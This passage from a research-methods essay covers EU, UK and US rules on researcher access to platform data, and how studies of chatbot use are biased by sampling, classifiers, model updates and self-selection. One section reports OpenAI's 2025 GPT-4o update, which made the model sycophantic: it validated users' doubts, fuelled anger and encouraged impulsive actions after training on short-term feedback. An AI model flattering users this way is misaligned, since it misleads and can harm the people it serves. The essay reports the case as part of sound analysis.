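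for people with and without the hostile feed. The gap of 12 points comes entirely from who received which feed. A researcher could remove it by comparing angry users with angry users, but the log may not show who was angry beforehand.

Interference is a problem even with perfect records of a randomised test. Records of tests on whole clusters of friends would help, but only if the company had already run such tests, because Article 40 lets researchers request data but not new experiments.

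Platforms also don't record most of the effects that social scientists care about, such as how people vote, how well they sleep or what they watch on television. The delegated act anticipates that researchers will combine platform data with other sources. They could, for example, survey users and ask permission to link the answers to exposure logs. This would bring back the problem of who volunteers, but researchers could now compare the volunteers' logs with everyone else's.

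### The case for strict vetting

An exposure history can reveal an illness, a sexual orientation or a plan to leave a partner, often without the user having posted anything. Removing names doesn't make it anonymous. Someone who knows three videos a colleague watched, and roughly when, might be able to find the colleague's file from that alone and read the rest. A university that leaked such files could seriously harm people who never agreed to be in the study.

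Goanta and Iamnitchi defend a heavy burden of proof, even after their own rejection. They consider research on systemic risks to be among the most sensitive work anyone can do with social media data, since its aim is to find Europe's weak points. They write that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if access came without strict safeguards. Access also raises security concerns, because a detailed description of how a platform detects fake accounts would help the people who create them.

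Companies made similar arguments while the Commission was drafting the rules, saying that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Bruns notes that the same companies regularly sell data. That weakens their claim to be protecting users, but researchers could still mishandle the data.

Not all requests carry the same risk. A list of the dates on which a company changed its ranking and a table of average results from an A/B test contain no personal data. Some of these records may contain trade secrets, but a regulator could protect those by delaying publication or leaving out details. The delegated act requires regulators to match the conditions of access to the sensitivity of the data, so they could already approve such requests with lighter security requirements. They could also use these cases to test the procedure before anyone receives individual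 users' histories.

Strict security also makes research harder to check, because referees and rival researchers can't verify an analysis if only the original team may see the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review. Letting a second vetted team work in the same secure environment would partly solve the problem. The delegated act requires the operator of such an environment to supply enough computing power for the project, but it doesn't provide for independent replication.

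### Plans in the United Kingdom

British researchers have no equivalent right yet. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to create a system of data access for online safety research, but it hasn't done so. In September 2026 a taskforce funded by the public research programme Smart Data Research UK published its proposals. After collecting evidence for a year, it found that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

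Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, who was the report's lead author, explains that the taskforce recommends developing three routes together:

- **Scraping.** Regulators would first publish clearer guidance for research in the public interest. Later, a law could protect researchers who follow certain rules.
- **Data donation.** Companies would standardise the files that users can download. Eventually, users might be able to let researchers receive their data continuously.
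- **A data intermediary.** An independent body with legal powers would give researchers access to platform data that they can't get by scraping or donation.

The intermediary is the main difference from the EU's system, in which each team applies separately and the company provides the data. An intermediary could check security once and serve many projects, which would spare universities some of the work that Goanta and Iamnitchi describe. It could also keep old records that a company might delete. But somebody has to fund it and decide how it will deal with the companies, and holding data from several platforms would make it an attractive target for hackers. Scraping guidance could come much sooner, but it wouldn't help research on non-public data.

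### Legal risk in the United States

The United States has no general law that gives researchers access to platform data. Boutopoulou notes that senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but it remains a bill. American researchers can apply for European data under Article 40(4), since applicants don't have to be based in the EU. But their project must concern risks in the EU, so this route is of little use for studying an American election.

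Researchers who collect data without permission used to worry most about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. That risk has fallen. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, explain that the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, and that the Justice Department announced a year later that it would avoid charging people for good-faith security research. A company can still suspend researchers' accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service. Lawyers have found arguments against such terms, but it isn't clear how well those arguments will work.

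Xiao and colleagues think that researchers who study platforms may risk breaking fraud laws, which concern deception rather than access. Many people now assume that these researchers face only civil lawsuits. The team noticed the problem while planning a test of online age checks, in which participants would have worn disguises and shown various identity cards. They had designed the study so that nobody would enter a system without permission, but it still involved giving false information.

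Sock puppets raise the same issue. A scraper that copies public pages under its own name may deceive nobody, but a sock puppet may need an invented name, a false date of birth and a disguised location. Audits often have to vary these details. An earlier book on phishing argued that researchers aren't committing fraud because they don't intend to benefit from the deception. Xiao and colleagues think the legal question is harder than that. They also warn that governments might use criminal law to deter research that embarrasses them, such as work on political disinformation.

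This analysis covers what prosecutors could do and isn't evidence that they often do it. But even a small risk of a criminal charge can deter a doctoral student or a university lawyer. Researchers in Europe don't have complete protection either. The Commission's decision on X supports scraping of public data by researchers who qualify under Article 40(12), but it doesn't clearly cover accounts with false identities. An audit with sock puppets could therefore still break a platform's terms, even if it is meant to check the company's compliance with the DSA.

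## Studies of people who use AI chatbots

A chatbot generates the text its users read, whereas a feed shows posts that other people wrote. Researchers face the same three problems with both. A chatbot's replies influence what its users type next, the company keeps the conversations, and it can change the model during a study.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to treat headaches. ChatGPT answers and offers a list of foods to avoid, then a weekly meal plan, then a shopping list, and the person replies "yes please" each time. Three of the person's four messages are about food, so an analyst who counts messages by topic would conclude that this person mainly wanted help with their diet.

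In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people. People followed a suggestion from the model in 18.3% of exchanges. After the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of conversations in which they did so at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

Both figures use a broad definition of following. If ChatGPT asks which country you live in and you answer, that counts, even though you may be getting the help you wanted. The second figure also depends on conversation length. If people follow a suggestion in 10% of exchanges, they will do so at least once in 19% of conversations with two exchanges and 47% of those with six. Researchers would have to remove the suggestions for a random group of users to find out what people would have asked without them.

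### How companies measure use

OpenAI can draw a random sample of everything people type into ChatGPT. A team from the company and Harvard did this for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the sample contained 1.58 million messages from May 2024 to July 2025, all sent by logged-in adults with consumer accounts. An automated system classified the messages. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70%.

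That growth may partly reflect work messages moving to business accounts, which the sample left out, rather than people losing interest in using ChatGPT for work. Suppose 53 of every 100 messages are personal and 47 are for work. If employers then buy company accounts and 27 of the work messages move there, 53 of the remaining 73 are personal, or 73%, although nobody has changed what they ask. Chatterji and colleagues found that work messages on consumer accounts also kept growing, but more slowly, so such a move can't be the only cause. The study can't show how much it contributed.

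The results also depend on what the company samples. Suppose 90 people each ask one factual question, and one other person has ten conversations about a relationship, with 30 messages in each. Relationships account for 10% of conversations, 77% of messages and about 1% of users. The 2025 study sampled conversations and then picked a message from each. OpenAI samples messages directly for Signals, its regularly updated set of statistics, and notes that this changes some of the reported shares. Someone who compared the two could mistake the effect of the new sampling method for a change in behaviour.

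Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, changed its sampling too. Earlier editions of its Economic Index each used about a week of conversations. The sample for the March 2026 edition covered 5–12 February, the week Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. For the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day. Personal conversations rose from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, just before the American filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Data from a single week could easily have given a misleading picture of personal use or tax questions.

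The June edition also linked conversations to a survey of about 9,700 users. Respondents who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. Anthropic accepts that enthusiasm for AI could explain both the delegation and the optimism. The sample was also unusual, since only 12% of respondents were women and roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

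Both companies classify conversations with language models, and even a fairly accurate classifier can badly misjudge how common a rare kind of use is. Suppose 5% of exchanges treat the chatbot as a companion. A classifier recognises 80% of these but also applies the label to 10% of all other exchanges. It will report

$$0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 13.5\%$$

which is nearly three times the true share. Karnam and colleagues reported a companion share of 14.2%, using labels from GPT-4o that were correct for 72% of a small test sample. The true share could therefore be quite different, though the errors would have to change over time to produce a false trend.

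### What outsiders can check

Karnam and colleagues could at least read some of the conversations and publish an error rate, but readers of the companies' statistics can't. OpenAI (2026) explains that in Signals it releases no message text, omits results for small groups and adds random noise. It also excludes people who opted out of having their data used for training. These are sensible privacy protections, but they mean that outsiders can reuse the totals without being able to test the categories behind them. ChatGPT's designation under the DSA may eventually let vetted researchers request more data.

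In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, design their own studies of Claude conversations. Each team wrote a set of questions, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per team, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and percentages. The contract let Anthropic review the teams' work for inaccuracies, privacy problems, confidential information and material that could help with misuse, but not block unwelcome findings.

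The main difficulty was checking Claude's answers. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the company deleted one of the Oxford team's questions because its wording had probably produced misleading categories. The teams had first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on it failed on the Claude data.

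The Stanford team found that in over half of conversations, people delegated work that would affect others or be hard to undo. Anthropic might not have looked for this result. But it depends on how Claude classified work as consequential, and the team couldn't read even 100 of the conversations to see whether they agreed. Researchers could ask some Claude users for permission to read their conversations, label them by hand and compare the labels with Claude's.

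### Emotional use

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT that people often treat as one. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) includes an analysis of OpenAI's logs. The team compared heavy users of voice mode with a random group of other users, applied automated classifiers to their conversations and surveyed them through a pop-up. This comparison can show whether heavy users have more emotional conversations, but not whether those conversations make people lonely or lonely people have more of them.

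The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), was a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. The team assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, then measured outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation despite the randomisation, and is no better evidence of cause than the same pattern in the logs. Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so it couldn't compare using one with not using one.

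An independent trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did make that comparison. Its 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Without the word-game group, a researcher might have taken any lasting habit as a sign that AI companions are addictive. The trial was small, though. If its two groups were equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the feed experiments. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion themselves, and people who do may respond differently.

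*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people. But only 439 users (37%) answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman model, which estimates who is likely to return and adjusts the results. This correction depends on assumptions about the people who are missing. And because users weren't randomly assigned to have a companion, a bad year could have caused both the lower well-being and the continued use.

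### When the model changes during a study

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It uses signals such as users' thumbs-up ratings in training, so this was a feedback loop like those in ranked feeds.

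Suppose a four-week trial of emotional dependence included the days when GPT-4o was sycophantic. If each day with the sycophantic version raised dependence by 0.1 points and the ordinary version had no effect, someone who used the sycophantic version for four days would finish the trial 0.4 points more dependent. The researchers would attribute this increase to "GPT-4o". As with Facebook's emergency changes in 2020, the result would be correct for those four weeks, but a team that repeated the trial in June would find no effect.

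This update was unusual because users noticed it and OpenAI explained it. Willison (2025), drawing on OpenAI's account, notes that OpenAI had already made five major updates to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch, all under the same name. A researcher who recorded only the model's name couldn't have told the updated versions apart.

Gradual changes to a chatbot can look like changes in its users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a study also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They labelled a conversation as expressive if most of the user's messages shared feelings, statements or reflections. The expressive share of people's conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three months of use and their last three, which were typically 20 months apart. The increase occurred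 within individuals, so new kinds of users can't explain it. The researchers describe it as a change in behaviour.

People probably did become more expressive, but the chatbot may have caused the change. People who had joined at different times changed at the same dates. If experience alone made people more expressive, those who started earlier should have changed earlier. A shared cause, such as a new model or a new attitude to chatbots in society, fits this pattern better. Karnam and colleagues studied a different group of people and found that the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like language, such as claims to have feelings, rose from 30% to around 60% after mid-2024, while the share of users' messages with such language stayed between 20% and 30%. This suggests that the model's manner changed more than its users' did.

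The word "expressive" can mislead as well. One of the researchers read 400 of these conversations and found that nearly all contained a request for information, advice or help with a task. People were often describing their circumstances to get a better answer.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

Better models can also make people unwilling to take part in a study. METR had this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up programming. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. According to Dubach, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

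METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks now took the original developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR doesn't trust these estimates, because more developers were refusing to join a study in which they would have to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30–50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI.

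Here is how that can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the rest, so it saves 35% overall. The developer can't bear to do the second kind by hand and submits only ten of them. The trial then contains 60 tasks with an average saving of

$$\frac{50 \times 10\% + 10 \times 60\%}{60} \approx 18\%$$

Those 60 tasks are still randomly assigned to AI or no AI, so the estimate is internally valid, but it leaves out the tasks people withheld. The gap between this estimate and the average effect across all tasks will also tend to widen as AI improves, because people will withhold more of the tasks on which AI saves them the most time.

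METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some participants. A few problems arose after random assignment, so they can bias even the comparison within the trial. Some developers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the hardest tasks without AI, the ones they finish are easier than those done with AI, and the benefit of AI looks too small. Others ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and found it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

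METR still thinks, mostly from conversations with developers, that AI was probably speeding them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That is reasonable, although the first trial showed how wrong developers can be about how much AI speeds them up. The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and shouldn't be used as an estimate for current ones.

Each alternative that METR lists has a drawback. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing them, but those tasks might not resemble their real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent that choice, but even fewer people would agree to work entirely without AI. Shorter trials with higher pay are the most promising of the three because they might persuade more people to work without AI for a while, but they would miss effects that take months to appear.

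METR is also using the Claude logs from Anthropic's pilot, where nobody has to give up AI. Claude estimates how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compares this with the time it actually took. In a check against an earlier study, Claude's estimates correlated with developers' real times. But if Claude always estimated twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect and AI would still appear to halve the time for a task on which it saved nothing. Comparisons between two Claude models are safer, since this error would cancel out if both models received similar tasks.

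### A fixed model or the real product

Researchers can avoid surprise updates by sending their questions to a fixed version of a model through an API. If they report the version, settings and prompts, another team can repeat the test while the company still offers that version. The replies may still vary by chance, but the team can measure the variation by asking each question many times.

Most people use a product such as ChatGPT rather than the API, and the features it adds around the model can change the reply. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes one of these features, a memory that stores details from a user's conversations for later use. Suppose a researcher sends "Should I quit my job?" through the API and gets a cautious answer. A person who has complained to ChatGPT about their boss for six months may get a different answer to the same question. Both results are correct,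 but a researcher who wants to know what this person experienced needs the second one.

How people use AI can differ greatly between products even when the models are similar. Anthropic rated how much users left for Claude to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in its chat products. Among sessions that used Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. Part of the gap reflects different tasks, but people also delegated more in Claude Code when they were producing the same kind of thing.

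A fixed version of a model is better for testing how one of its properties, such as flattery, affects people, because researchers can hold everything else constant. But to learn how ChatGPT affects its users, they have to study ChatGPT itself, which may change during the study. Sending ChatGPT the same few dozen questions from a new account every day would make the results easier to interpret. Many updates would show up as a sudden change in the answers, though not one that affected only users with a long chat history.

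### Public and donated conversations

People outside AI companies who want to read actual conversations usually start with the WildChat dataset. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) says the largest version covers April 2023 to July 2025. Anyone can re-analyse the data, which is a great advantage over company statistics. But the public release excludes conversations flagged as toxic, so it can't show how common they are.

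WildChat is also a poor guide to long-term use. Karnam and colleagues counted 2.6 million users, and nearly 95% of them had only one conversation. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, the minimum for joining Karnam and colleagues' own study. A sample of these heavy users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 in the donated histories. People may write less when they know researchers will read their messages, or they may use a free website for quick questions and keep longer discussions for their own accounts.

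Another source of public conversations is those that users shared themselves. For a 2025 analysis, the Washington Post downloaded 93,268 shared ChatGPT conversations from the Internet Archive and kept the 47,000 that were recent and mainly in English. Its methodology, which aritang reproduces, gives a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points for the 500 that people classified by hand. This margin covers only random sampling error among shared conversations, not any difference between the conversations people share and those they keep private.

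Donated chat histories record use of the real product and go back years, to a time when users didn't expect researchers to read them. They have the usual self-selection problem, since users choose whether to donate, and the way each study recruits leaves further gaps in the sample.

| Source | Whose conversations | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Random sample of consumer ChatGPT accounts | Children, business accounts |
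| WildChat | Visitors to a free chatbot service | Most long-term users |
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 paid volunteers in the United States and four EU countries | Occasional users, nearly everyone over 65 |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 1,252 people in four countries who do small paid tasks online | Most office workers, people who use other assistants |

None of these sources covers company accounts, so all of them probably understate how much people use chatbots for work. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that work made up 18.5% of conversations in India, compared with OpenAI's global figure of 27%. They attribute the difference to their younger sample, which included many students. Donated data can still reveal uses that OpenAI's topic categories obscure. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella grouped conversations by content instead of by those categories, translation between Urdu and English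 was the largest group in Pakistan, and many Nigerians were asking about current affairs.

Deleted conversations are also missing from donated histories, and OpenAI removes them from the data behind Signals. People may be most likely to delete a conversation about an illness, an affair or a crisis. If so, studies of emotional use are missing some of the most relevant conversations.
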